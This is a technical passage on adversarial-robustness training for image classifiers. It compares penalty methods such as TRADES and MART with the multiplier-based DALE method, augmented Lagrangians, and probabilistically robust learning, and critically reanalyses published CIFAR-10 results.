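Moro and Chamon apply the same idea to networks trained to solve differential equations, where sampling is much easier. The loss at a point in space and time measures how badly the network violates the equation there, and the worst point takes the place of the worst perturbation. In their convection problem, which describes a quantity carried along at a fixed speed, a point has only two coordinates.

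They also set the threshold to zero, but they sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It proposes a random move and always accepts it if the loss rises. If the loss falls, it accepts the move with probability equal to the new loss divided by the old one, so it accepts a move from a loss of 0.4 to 0.2 with probability 1/2. The method needs no derivatives of the loss with respect to the point, and the unknown denominator cancels from the ratio.

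For each pass of training, Moro and Chamon discarded the first 4,000 sampling steps and used 1,000 sampled points. On the high-speed convection problem, their method had an average solution error of 3.74%, compared with 56.5% for a standard method that samples points uniformly. On an easier reaction–diffusion problem, the standard method did better, with an error of 0.745% against 1.82%. Their method took about five times as much computation. It also adjusted the loss weights during training, so the sampling alone may not explain the improvement.

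The over-smoothed density is almost useless for a CIFAR-10 perturbation, which has 3,072 coordinates. If the loss has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under uniform sampling, its expected value under the over-smoothed density is $m+v/m$. In the interval example this is $0.5+0.167=0.667$. If the loss is instead the average of 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, the worst loss is still 1, but the variance falls to about 0.000027 and the expected loss under this density falls to 0.50005. Even perfect sampling from the density would be hardly better than adding uniform noise.

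A high threshold would solve this problem but make sampling harder. Uniform draws in the same example have a standard deviation of $1/192$, so a threshold of 0.7 lies about 38 standard deviations above their mean. The density is then zero on almost all of $\Delta$, and a sampler that starts there has no gradient to follow. If the loss is continuous and $\gamma>0$, the density falls to zero continuously and only its slope jumps, although Robey and colleagues say that a nonzero threshold makes the density discontinuous.

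Lowering the temperature concentrates the samples without creating a flat region. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, the expected loss rises from about 0.63 at $T=0.0003$ to 0.91 at $T=0.00003$. But a low temperature traps the sampler on local peaks. Suppose every path from a lower peak to a higher one passes through perturbations with half the lower peak's loss. The density there is half that of the lower peak at $T=1$, but only $2^{-20}$ of it, or about a millionth, at $T=0.05$, so the sampler rarely crosses. PGD can also get stuck on local peaks, and the usual remedy of restarting from several random points applies to both.

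The sampler leaves out the accept-or-reject step that would correct its errors. According to Robey's thesis, it still approaches the target distribution if the density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave in $\delta$. The over-smoothed density for a linear two-class classifier with the cross-entropy is log-concave. Robey also gives the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example of log-concavity, but a deep network's loss generally has many peaks as $\delta$ varies, which a log-concave density can't have. The thesis leaves better choices of $\mu$ and $\gamma$ and faster samplers to future work.

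Even a perfect sampler would not certify a network, because sampling, like PGD, gives only a lower bound on the robust loss.

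## Training with fixed penalties and with multipliers

Training has to balance the perturbed images from an attack or a sampler against the clean ones. A penalty method adds up several losses using weights that the designer fixes in advance. A multiplier method sets a limit on one of the losses and adjusts that loss's weight during training. Robey and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 in 2021, but they overstate how clearly their results support the multiplier method.

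### Three penalty methods

The best-known penalty methods penalize the change in the network's output when an attack perturbs the input. Here $p(x)$ denotes the network's class probabilities, $z(x)$ its logits, and $\delta$ the perturbation the attack finds.

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, trains on clean and perturbed images together and penalizes the distance between their logits:

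$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda\,\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2^2.$$

TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), uses the cross-entropy on the clean image only. Robustness enters through the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs:

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

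The TRADES attack looks for the $\delta$ that makes this divergence as large as possible, so it doesn't need the label.

MART, by Wang and colleagues (2019), concentrates on images that the network already finds difficult:

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x+\delta)\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The second term lowers the highest probability that the network assigns to a wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ makes the penalty small on images that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

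Robey and colleagues took the weights from the original papers: $\lambda=1$ for ALP, $\beta=6$ for TRADES and $\lambda=5$ for MART. A made-up example with two classes shows what these weights trade. Both networks below give the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the perturbed image, but the first is more confident on the clean one. (For ALP, the two logits add up to zero.)

| Probability on clean image | Probability on perturbed image | Clean cross-entropy | ALP loss | TRADES loss | MART loss |
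|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.05 |

All three methods give the second network a lower loss, although it is worse on the clean image and no better on the perturbed one. The penalties shrink as the two outputs get closer, and a network can bring them closer by becoming less confident on clean images. With TRADES, the first network has the lower loss when $\beta$ is below about 1.23. The difference in loss is much smaller for MART because it multiplies the first network's divergence by only 0.1.

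A designer cannot predict from these formulas what clean accuracy a given $\beta$ will produce. Robey and colleagues add that a good weight depends on the network, the losses and the data, so a value that works for one task may not work for another.

### DALE step by step

Robey and colleagues call their multiplier method Semi-Infinite Dual Adversarial Learning, or DALE. It allows three different losses: $\ell_{\text{pert}}$ for the search over perturbations, $\ell_{\text{ro}}$ for robust training and $\ell_{\text{nom}}$ for clean images. The designer chooses the limit $\rho$ on the nominal loss, and the multiplier $\nu$ starts at zero. Training then repeats these operations:

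1. Take a batch of $m$ images and set every perturbation $\delta_i$ to zero.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of $\log\ell_{\text{pert}}$ with respect to $\delta_i$, add a little noise, take a step of size $\eta$ along the signs and project back onto $\Delta$. Do this $L$ times.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta_p}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_\theta\Big[\ell_{\text{ro}}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)+\nu\,\ell_{\text{nom}}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\Big].$$
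4. After going through the batches, compare the average nominal loss on the training set with the limit:
$$\nu\leftarrow\Big[\nu+\eta_d\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ell_{\text{nom}}(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)-\rho\Big)\Big]_+.$$

The second operation is the noisy search from the previous section. The third is an ordinary training step on a weighted sum, as in a penalty method. Suppose that raising one of the network's weights increases the robust loss at a rate of 2 and decreases the nominal loss at a rate of 10. With $\nu=0.05$, the combined gradient is $2-0.5=1.5$, so the step lowers the weight. With $\nu=0.3$, it is $2-3=-1$, so the step raises the weight, which reduces the loss on clean images.

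The fourth operation distinguishes DALE from a penalty method. With $\rho=0.8$, $\nu=0.05$ and the step size $\eta_d=0.001$ that Robey and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a nominal loss of 1.2 exceeds the limit by 0.4, so $\nu$ rises to $0.05+0.001\cdot0.4=0.0504$. If the loss then falls to 0.7, 0.1 below the limit, $\nu$ drops to 0.0503. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ keep $\nu$ from falling below zero. In a run with $\rho=0.7$, the nominal loss began above the limit and $\nu$ grew for several passes through the data. Once the loss met the limit, $\nu$ shrank and the robust loss supplied more of the training signal.

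These steps are tiny, so it matters how often they happen. The published listing makes one update per pass, which gives only 200 updates in the whole CIFAR-10 run. Even if the nominal loss stayed 0.4 above the limit throughout, $\nu$ would reach only 0.08. With an update after every batch, or about 390 per pass, $\nu$ would reach the same value in half a pass. Anyone reproducing the method therefore has to decide which schedule to use.

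### A divergence as the robust loss

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for both $\ell_{\text{pert}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ro}}$, and the cross-entropy only for $\ell_{\text{nom}}$. This choice has several consequences that are not apparent from the general description of the method.

The search can start from a small random $\delta$ but not from $\delta=0$, where the two outputs are identical, so their divergence is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

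The training objective also differs from the constrained problem in the theory, which minimizes the worst-case classification loss. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image has zero divergence, so it minimizes $\ell_{\text{ro}}$. Its nominal cross-entropy is $\log 10\approx2.30$. Besides protecting clean accuracy, the limit $\rho$ is therefore the only part of the problem that makes the network learn the labels, and with $\rho$ above 2.30 a constant network would solve the problem.

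With these losses, each weight update minimizes $\mathrm{KL}+\nu\,\mathrm{CE}$, where CE is the clean cross-entropy. TRADES minimizes $\mathrm{CE}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is $\beta$ times the same sum when $\nu=1/\beta$, so $\beta=6$ corresponds to $\nu\approx0.17$. DALE, as tested, is essentially TRADES with an adjustable $\nu$ and slightly noisier perturbations.

The noise is too small to change the search much, as explained in the previous section. Even if it goes directly into the perturbation, as in the 2021 listing, its coefficient is only about one eightieth of the PGD baseline's step of 2/255.

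### The 2021 results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, with ten attack steps per update. They tested each network with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD:

| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 28 |
| Training on FGSM | 72.6% | 49.7% | 40.7% | 53 |
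| Training on PGD | 83.8% | 53.7% | 48.1% | 288 |
| ALP | 75.9% | 55.0% | 48.8% | 341 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 55.2% | 49.6% | 422 |
| MART | 78.9% | 55.6% | 49.8% | 314 |
| DALE, $\rho=0.5$ | 86.0% | 54.4% | 48.4% | 421 |
| DALE, $\rho=0.8$ | 85.0% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 423 |
| DALE, $\rho=1.1$ | 82.1% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 421 |

The robust accuracies are far below those at the top of today's leaderboard, whose networks are larger and train on synthetic images. Within the table, DALE with $\rho=0.8$ is more accurate than PGD training by 1.2 points on clean images and 2.0 points under attack, and more accurate than TRADES by 4.3 and 0.5 points.

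The gain over TRADES under attack is too small to mean much. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone gives each figure a margin of about one point. The table also doesn't include repeated runs to show how much the results vary between random starts. The advantage in clean accuracy is much larger, and the experiments with a fixed $\nu$ help explain it.

On MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.3$ and a four-layer network, the methods' scores were closer together. DALE with $\rho=1$ scored 99.1% on clean images and 94.5% under a ten-step attack, while TRADES scored 98.9% and 94.0%. The paper presents the results on both datasets as state of the art. The summary of Robey's thesis makes the weaker claim that DALE performs similarly to the best baselines and in some cases better.

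A pass through the data takes about as long with DALE as with TRADES, and 15 times as long as in standard training. But DALE may need more passes. Robey and colleagues trained for 200 epochs so that the multiplier could settle before they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 150. They found that the baselines performed almost as well with a standard schedule of 120 epochs. At the measured speeds, these schedules would take 23.5 hours for DALE, 14.1 for TRADES and 9.6 for PGD training.

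A weaker search could recover some of that time. With $\rho=1$, Robey and colleagues varied the number of search steps per update:

| Steps | PGD training: clean | PGD training: under attack | DALE: clean | DALE: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 23.7% | 87.2% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 41.5% | 84.0% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 48.1% | 82.2% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 48.3% | 81.0% | 51.4% |

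With three steps, DALE did better than ten-step PGD training on both measures. In the timings above, each PGD step adds about 26 seconds to an epoch, so dropping seven of the ten steps would save roughly 180 of DALE's 422 seconds. The comparison doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect, because PGD training also differed from DALE in using the cross-entropy for its search and having no separate loss on clean images.

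### The effect of the limit

Lowering $\rho$ demands better performance on clean images and leaves less room for robustness. Robey and colleagues tried eleven limits on ResNet-18 and on the deeper ResNet-50. This table shows seven of them:

| Limit $\rho$ | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: PGD, 20 steps | ResNet-50: clean | ResNet-50: PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 93.8% | 16.7% |
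| 0.3 | 88.7% | 31.2% | 90.1% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 86.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.6 | 85.6% | 49.0% | 86.1% | 52.0% |
| 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% | 84.7% | 51.4% |
| 0.8 | 83.8% | 50.1% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 80.4% | 49.9% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes as the limit $\rho$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, where ResNet-18 loses 7 points of clean accuracy and gains 47 points under attack. Loosening the limit further adds little. On ResNet-50, robust accuracy peaks at $\rho=0.6$ and then declines. The decline doesn't contradict the theory. A looser limit can't raise the lowest achievable value of the training objective, but here that objective is a divergence, and a network can lower it by becoming less certain without classifying more perturbed images correctly.

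The published results give accuracies on test images but losses only on training images, so they don't show whether the networks met their limits on new data.

The clean accuracy of ResNet-18 at $\rho=0.8$ is listed as 83.8% here and as 85.0% in the comparison with other methods, though both entries give the same accuracies under the two attacks. One of the clean accuracies must be a mistake or come from another run. Robey and colleagues also claim that DALE with $\rho=0.8$ is the only method to exceed 85% on clean images and 50% under attack. If the lower figure is right, $\rho=0.8$ does not meet both thresholds, but $\rho=0.7$ still does, with 85.3% on clean images and 50.3% under attack. The comparison in the main text also contains a smaller error, attributing the results for $\rho=1.1$ to $\rho=1.0$.

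### Fixed weights in the same algorithm

The most informative experiment removes the multiplier update. Robey and colleagues ran DALE with ten fixed values of $\nu$ and otherwise the same algorithm, again on ResNet-18:

| Fixed $\nu$ | Equivalent TRADES weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 86.3% | 48.2% |
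| 0.5 | 2 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

They conclude that DALE's strong robust performance depends on adjusting $\nu$, because none of these networks matches the robustness of the best DALE networks. But the gap may come from the range of fixed weights tested. With $\nu$ fixed at 0.1, the network beats DALE on both measures at $\rho=0.5$ (86.0% and 48.4%) and at $\rho=0.6$. DALE is ahead only at the more robust end, with $\rho$ at 0.7 or above. Robustness was still rising as the fixed weight fell to 0.1, the smallest value in the experiment, so a weight of 0.05 or 0.02 might have matched the more robust DALE networks too.

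The same experiment suggests that DALE's advantage over TRADES may not come from the multiplier. A fixed $\nu$ between 0.1 and 0.2 gave a clean accuracy of about 86.5%, while TRADES with the equivalent weight of 6 reached 80.7%. Neither method adjusts its weight, so something else must cause the gap of nearly six points.

One possible explanation is the scale of the loss. At $\nu=1/6$, DALE's loss and gradient are one sixth of those of TRADES. With the same optimizer settings, this amounts to running TRADES with a learning rate one sixth as large and weight decay six times as strong. Robey and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0035, so the equivalent value for TRADES would be 0.021. Scale may also explain why clean accuracy fell when $\nu$ rose from 0.5 to 1.0, even though a higher $\nu$ should favour clean images. Doubling $\nu$ makes the loss larger relative to the weight decay, so the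 network has more freedom to overfit. Rescaling the TRADES loss or retuning its learning rate and weight decay could test this.

Robey and colleagues chose hyperparameters by accuracy under PGD on a small validation set and, according to Robey's thesis, also kept the version of each network that did best on that set. They then tested with PGD again. For every method in the comparison, this procedure can favour a network on which PGD is bad at finding adversarial examples. A half-point difference between two methods could easily change sign under a stronger test such as AutoAttack.

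### A limit on the robust loss

Chamon and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, minimizing the nominal loss while limiting the loss on adversarial images. The multiplier then applies to the adversarial loss, so a high value gives more weight to robustness.

They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but against a weaker adversary, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 or 0.02. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, less than a third of the usual benchmark radius. They trained with five attack steps of size $\varepsilon/3$ and tested with 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/30$, taking the worst result of ten restarts. The limit on the adversarial loss was 0.1 or 0.4.

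Chamon and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had 85.4% accuracy on clean test images, but its accuracy fell below 15% under attack at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Adversarial training for 300 epochs raised robust accuracy up to fourfold but lowered clean accuracy. They report that their constrained networks were much more robust than the ordinary one and more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ones. Constrained training took 2 to 5 times as many epochs as adversarial training, depending on how hard the constraint was to meet.

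With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a limit of 0.1, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. At its peak, the clean images accounted for less than half a percent of the total weight. By the end, the adversarial images had little influence. A fixed weight cannot change during training in this way. Chamon and colleagues suggest that the constraint first moves the network to a favourable region, after which a small multiplier is enough to keep it there.

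They tested this idea by continuing to train a constrained network on the nominal loss alone. The resulting network was less robust than the constrained one but more robust than a network trained on the nominal loss from a random start. So the nominal loss has minima that differ in robustness, and the starting point affects which of them training finds. They also cite earlier findings that using adversarial training only in the first part of a run can produce more robust networks.

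A multiplier may also be near zero because a large network has memorized the training images and their perturbed copies. Training measures the constraint on those images, so once their adversarial loss is below the limit, the multiplier falls whether or not the network is robust on new images. The tests on new images show some robustness, but the multiplier alone doesn't measure how much.

The description of the update also appears incomplete. Chamon and colleagues write that they updated the multiplier once per epoch using the Adam optimizer with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it typically moves a parameter by about the step size each update. At 0.001 per epoch, the multiplier would need around 200,000 epochs to reach 200.

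### How often to update the multiplier

The guarantees for multiplier training assume that the weights come close to a minimum of the Lagrangian before each change of $\nu$. Chamon and colleagues give a step size and a number of rounds for this procedure. With one constraint and the earlier notation, these are

$$s\le\frac{2\zeta}{B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\approx\frac{\nu_\star^2}{2sM\alpha},$$

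where $\nu_\star$ is the best multiplier. Take a largest loss of $B=6.9$, a sampling error of $\zeta=0.03$, $M\alpha=0.02$ and $\nu_\star=1$. The step size is then at most about 0.0013, and the procedure needs roughly 20,000 rounds. Each round trains the network to near its minimum, so nobody would follow this recipe for an image classifier. Chamon and colleagues say that designers usually find both settings by trial and error.

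In practice, training updates the weights and the multiplier together, with many more steps for the weights. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover this shortcut, but they found that it worked well when the multiplier changed more slowly than the weights.

The shortcut can also make the two chase each other. Suppose a single number $\theta$ controls the trade-off, with an objective loss of $1-\theta$ and a constrained loss of $\theta$, and the limit is 0.6. The solution is $\theta=0.6$ with $\nu=1$. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 are

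$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+0.1\,(1-\nu),\qquad\nu\leftarrow\nu+0.1\,(\theta-0.6).$$

While $\theta$ is above its limit of 0.6, $\nu$ grows. When $\theta$ has fallen back to 0.6, $\nu$ is well above 1, so $\theta$ keeps falling and the cycle reverses. One cycle takes about 63 steps, and the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% at each step. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't make $\theta$ and $\nu$ converge. The curvature of a real loss and the usual practice of lowering the learning rate can each damp such cycles, but neither is certain to.

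### Controllers and augmented Lagrangians

Engineers know this behaviour from control systems. The usual multiplier update adds up all past violations, which makes it an integral controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, for reinforcement learning, to add terms that respond to the current violation and to its trend. Without the trend term, the weight on the constrained loss becomes

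$$\big[\nu+\kappa\,(L_1(\theta)-c)\big]_+,$$

where $\nu$ still accumulates past violations and $\kappa$ sets the response to the current one.

In the example above, setting $\kappa=1$ changes the first update to $\theta\leftarrow\theta+0.1\,(1-\nu-(\theta-0.6))$. When $\theta$ is above 0.6, the extra term pushes it down before $\nu$ grows. The distance from the solution shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average. After 50 steps it is roughly a tenth of its initial value, whereas without the extra term it would have grown by 28%.

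Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, developed this approach for neural networks in general. They argue that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and speeds up ordinary training, doesn't stop multipliers from oscillating. This is relevant to the CIFAR-10 experiment of Chamon and colleagues, which used Adam, an optimizer that includes momentum.

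The augmented Lagrangian, a method from the 1960s, reaches the same correction from another direction. It adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian. For an inequality constraint with violation $g(\theta)=L_1(\theta)-c$, the function to minimize is

$$L_0(\theta)+\frac{1}{2\kappa}\Big(\big[\nu+\kappa\,g(\theta)\big]_+^2-\nu^2\Big).$$

Its gradient is $\nabla L_0+[\nu+\kappa g]_+\nabla L_1$, so the constrained loss gets the same weight as under the controller. The two methods can still differ in how they update $\nu$.

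The quadratic term also helps with the problem that no fixed weight may work. In the earlier example with three models and a limit of 0.6, the best model that met the limit was C, but the ordinary Lagrangian always preferred A or B. With $\nu=1$ and $\kappa=3$, the augmented Lagrangian gives:

| Model | Objective loss | Constrained loss | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
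| A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Now C has the lowest value, because the quadratic term penalizes A more for its violation and rewards B less for staying far below the limit. At $\nu=1$, C is lowest for any $\kappa$ above 2.5.

The quadratic term is harder to use in deep learning because training estimates the violation from small batches. The average of the squared batch violations exceeds the square of the average violation by the variance between batches. If a network meets its limit exactly but its batch loss has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average squared violation comes out as 0.04 instead of zero. Larger batches or running averages reduce this error.

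Cooper, an open-source library that Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues described in 2025, offers several such methods for PyTorch networks. The designer supplies the objective and the constraints, and the library updates the multipliers. The designer still has to choose the limits, the step sizes and $\kappa$.

### Constraints or well-tuned penalties

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give two main reasons for preferring constraints across deep learning. There may be no penalty weight for which the trained model both satisfies a requirement and performs as well as possible under it, and searching for a good weight takes many training runs.

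The first reason is correct for a weighted sum of losses, but it counts against the ordinary Lagrangian too, as the three-model example shows. What finds C is the different shape of the augmented Lagrangian, and a penalty can have a different shape as well. Charging a fixed weight $w$ only for the part of the constrained loss above the limit gives

$$L_0(\theta)+w\,\big[L_1(\theta)-c\big]_+.$$

With $w=2$, the totals are 0.8 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.6 for C, so this penalty selects C without a multiplier. Any $w$ above 1.5 also selects C. The designer has to guess a large enough weight, and the gradient jumps whenever the loss crosses the limit, which can make training unstable. But the penalty includes the designer's limit, which ALP, TRADES and MART leave out.

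Robey and colleagues also argue that, on new data, learning theory bounds only the total loss of a penalty method, while their result bounds the objective and the constraint separately. But their uniform convergence assumption applies to each loss separately, and it also covers networks trained with a penalty. If a network's nominal loss on the sample is at most $\rho$, its expected nominal loss is at most $\rho+\zeta_N$, whichever method trained it. The multiplier helps steer training toward the limit, but it doesn't make the limit more likely to hold on new data once training has met it.

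Training with multipliers saves some tuning, but less than it might seem. DALE has no fixed weight to choose, but Robey and colleagues still tried about half a dozen step sizes for the multiplier, about as many noise levels, and eleven limits. Chamon and colleagues chose their limits by trial and error to reach particular robust accuracies. A designer who wants a good balance but has no particular limit in mind has to compare several networks with either method. In that case, it is simpler to train one network for each of several fixed weights, and the fixed-weight results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this can work just as well.

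The case for a constraint is stronger when the limit comes from outside, for instance from a customer who won't accept worse everyday performance. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give some evidence for this, though they don't emphasize it. At each of the eleven limits, the clean accuracies of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were within 1.7 points of each other, so a limit chosen on one network gave a similar clean accuracy on the other. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 1.1 lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.0% to 82.1%, while raising the fixed weight tenfold kept it between 84.5% and 86.8%, with no steady trend. On this evidence, the limit $\rho$ controlled clean accuracy much better than the fixed weight $\nu$ did, even where it didn't produce a better network.

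## Other statistical requirements for robustness

The constrained problems so far limit an expected loss, either on clean inputs or under the worst perturbation of each input. A designer can also require something in between, such as correct predictions under most perturbations or an output that changes slowly wherever real data occur. If a limit cannot be met, training can loosen it.

### Correct on most perturbations

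Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw perturbations at random from a fixed distribution over $\Delta$, such as the uniform one, and tolerate errors on a fraction $\phi$ of them. An image counts as an error only if

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[\text{the prediction at }x+\delta\text{ is wrong}\big]>\phi.$$

With $\phi=0.01$, the network must classify the image correctly under at least 99% of perturbations.

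For a general loss, the worst case is replaced by the smallest number $u$ that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\phi$ of perturbations. This is the $1-\phi$ quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value at risk. In the earlier example with $\ell(\delta)=\delta$ on the interval from 0 to 1, a tolerance of $\phi=0.1$ gives $u=0.9$, which is between the average loss of 0.5 and the worst case of 1.

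Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had already proposed a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the measure raises the loss to the power $q$, averages the result over the perturbations and takes the $q$-th root. On the interval, the measure is 0.5 for $q=1$, 0.79 for $q=10$ and 0.95 for $q=100$. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear meaning for robustness, whereas $\phi$ is a share of the perturbations.

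### Conditional value at risk

The quantile is hard to minimize because it is neither smooth nor convex in the losses. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\phi$ of perturbations. In the interval example with $\phi=0.1$, the worst tenth runs from 0.9 to 1, so the CVaR is 0.95. It is never below the quantile, so a low CVaR ensures a low quantile. It also has a convenient formula:

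$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_\alpha\;\alpha+\frac1\phi\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(\delta)-\alpha\big]_+.$$

The best threshold $\alpha$ is the quantile itself. With $\alpha=0.9$, the average excess is 0.005, and $0.9+0.005/0.1=0.95$.

CVaR is also the largest average loss an adversary can cause by choosing a density over $\Delta$, as in the semi-infinite problem, if that density can nowhere exceed $1/\phi$ times the original one. For $\phi=0.1$, the adversary does best with a density of height 10 on the tenth of the interval where the loss is highest.

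Training alternates between the threshold and the weights:

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise the image's threshold $\alpha$ if more than $\phi M$ losses exceed it, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Repeat these two operations several times with new draws.
4. Update the weights to reduce the losses that exceed $\alpha$.

Suppose $M=100$, $\phi=0.1$, and 25 losses exceed the threshold. The gradient with respect to $\alpha$ is $1-25/10=-1.5$, so a step of size 0.01 raises $\alpha$ by 0.015. The threshold settles when about ten losses exceed it.

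This search is convex in $\alpha$ for any network and doesn't require gradients with respect to the image. Robey and colleagues report that their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. However, a small tolerance requires many draws. With $\phi=0.01$ and 20 draws, there is an 82% chance that none comes from the worst 1%.

### Accuracy and sample complexity

Robey and colleagues prove that tolerating a few errors nearly removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in one idealized problem. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and unit variance in every direction. Perturbations are uniform in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon<\|\mu\|_2$. If a classifier may err on a fixed fraction $\phi$ of perturbations, with $0<\phi\le 1/2$, the best linear classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible clean error by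 an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. At $\phi=0$, the excess does not shrink as $d$ grows.

In 3,072 dimensions (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), with $\|\mu\|_2=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and equally common classes, the clean error is 2.3%, the error with $\phi=0.01$ is 2.5%, and the worst-case error is 15.9%. Only the component of $\delta$ along $\mu$ affects the error, and its standard deviation is only $\varepsilon/55$ because there are so many dimensions. So 99% of perturbations push a point towards the boundary by less than $0.042\,\varepsilon$.

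When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is optimal under all three definitions of error. 2.5% is lower than 15.9% only because the requirement is weaker.

Their result on sample complexity is also narrower than the claim in their introduction. For any $\phi_0$ between 0 and 1/2, they construct a hypothesis class that requires on the order of $\log_2(1/\phi_0)$ samples for worst-case robustness but only a constant number for tolerances between $\phi_0$ and $1-\phi_0$. For $\phi_0=0.001$, the logarithm is about 10. In the introduction, they say that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, which isn't true of every class. For some classes of finite VC dimension, which suffices for ordinary learning, no algorithm can reliably pick a good function under the relaxed loss.

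### The excluded perturbations

Robey and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10 with uniform $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255. The last two columns give the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 90% or 99% of random perturbations.

| Method | Clean | Random perturbations | PGD attack | Correct on 90% | Correct on 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
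| Standard training | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Standard training with random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% |
| Method of Rice and colleagues | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 79.50% | 74.76% |
| PGD training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

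Their method loses about half a point of clean accuracy relative to standard training and has the best accuracy under random perturbations. They report a lead of more than six points at the 99% level, but the lead over DALE is 5.65 points. On MNIST, the lead at that level is only 0.2 points.

One objection is that an adversary doesn't choose perturbations at random. A gradient attack searches for the fraction of perturbations on which the requirement allows the network to fail. The network withstands 99% of random perturbations on 88.55% of the test images, but PGD finds a harmful perturbation for all but 0.71% of the test images. That 0.71% is slightly lower than the figure for standard training.

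The Gaussian example shows why the excluded fraction $\phi$ matters so much. For a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions, being correct on 99% of the ball is equivalent to withstanding every perturbation of length up to $0.042\,\varepsilon$. Excluding only one in a million perturbations raises this length to just about $0.086\,\varepsilon$. Robey and colleagues report that lowering $\phi$ raised accuracy under PGD but reduced clean accuracy. But random draws can't bring this method close to the worst case in so many dimensions. In the example, the chance that a draw pushes a point more than half of $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary is below $10^{-190}$.

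Probabilistic robustness is a better fit for sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chooses. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes these from disturbances chosen by an adversary, and treats probabilistic robustness as a statistical inference problem. Sampling can be used to test it for any network. If 299 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all perturbations cause an error. This conclusion holds only for the distribution from which the perturbations were sampled.

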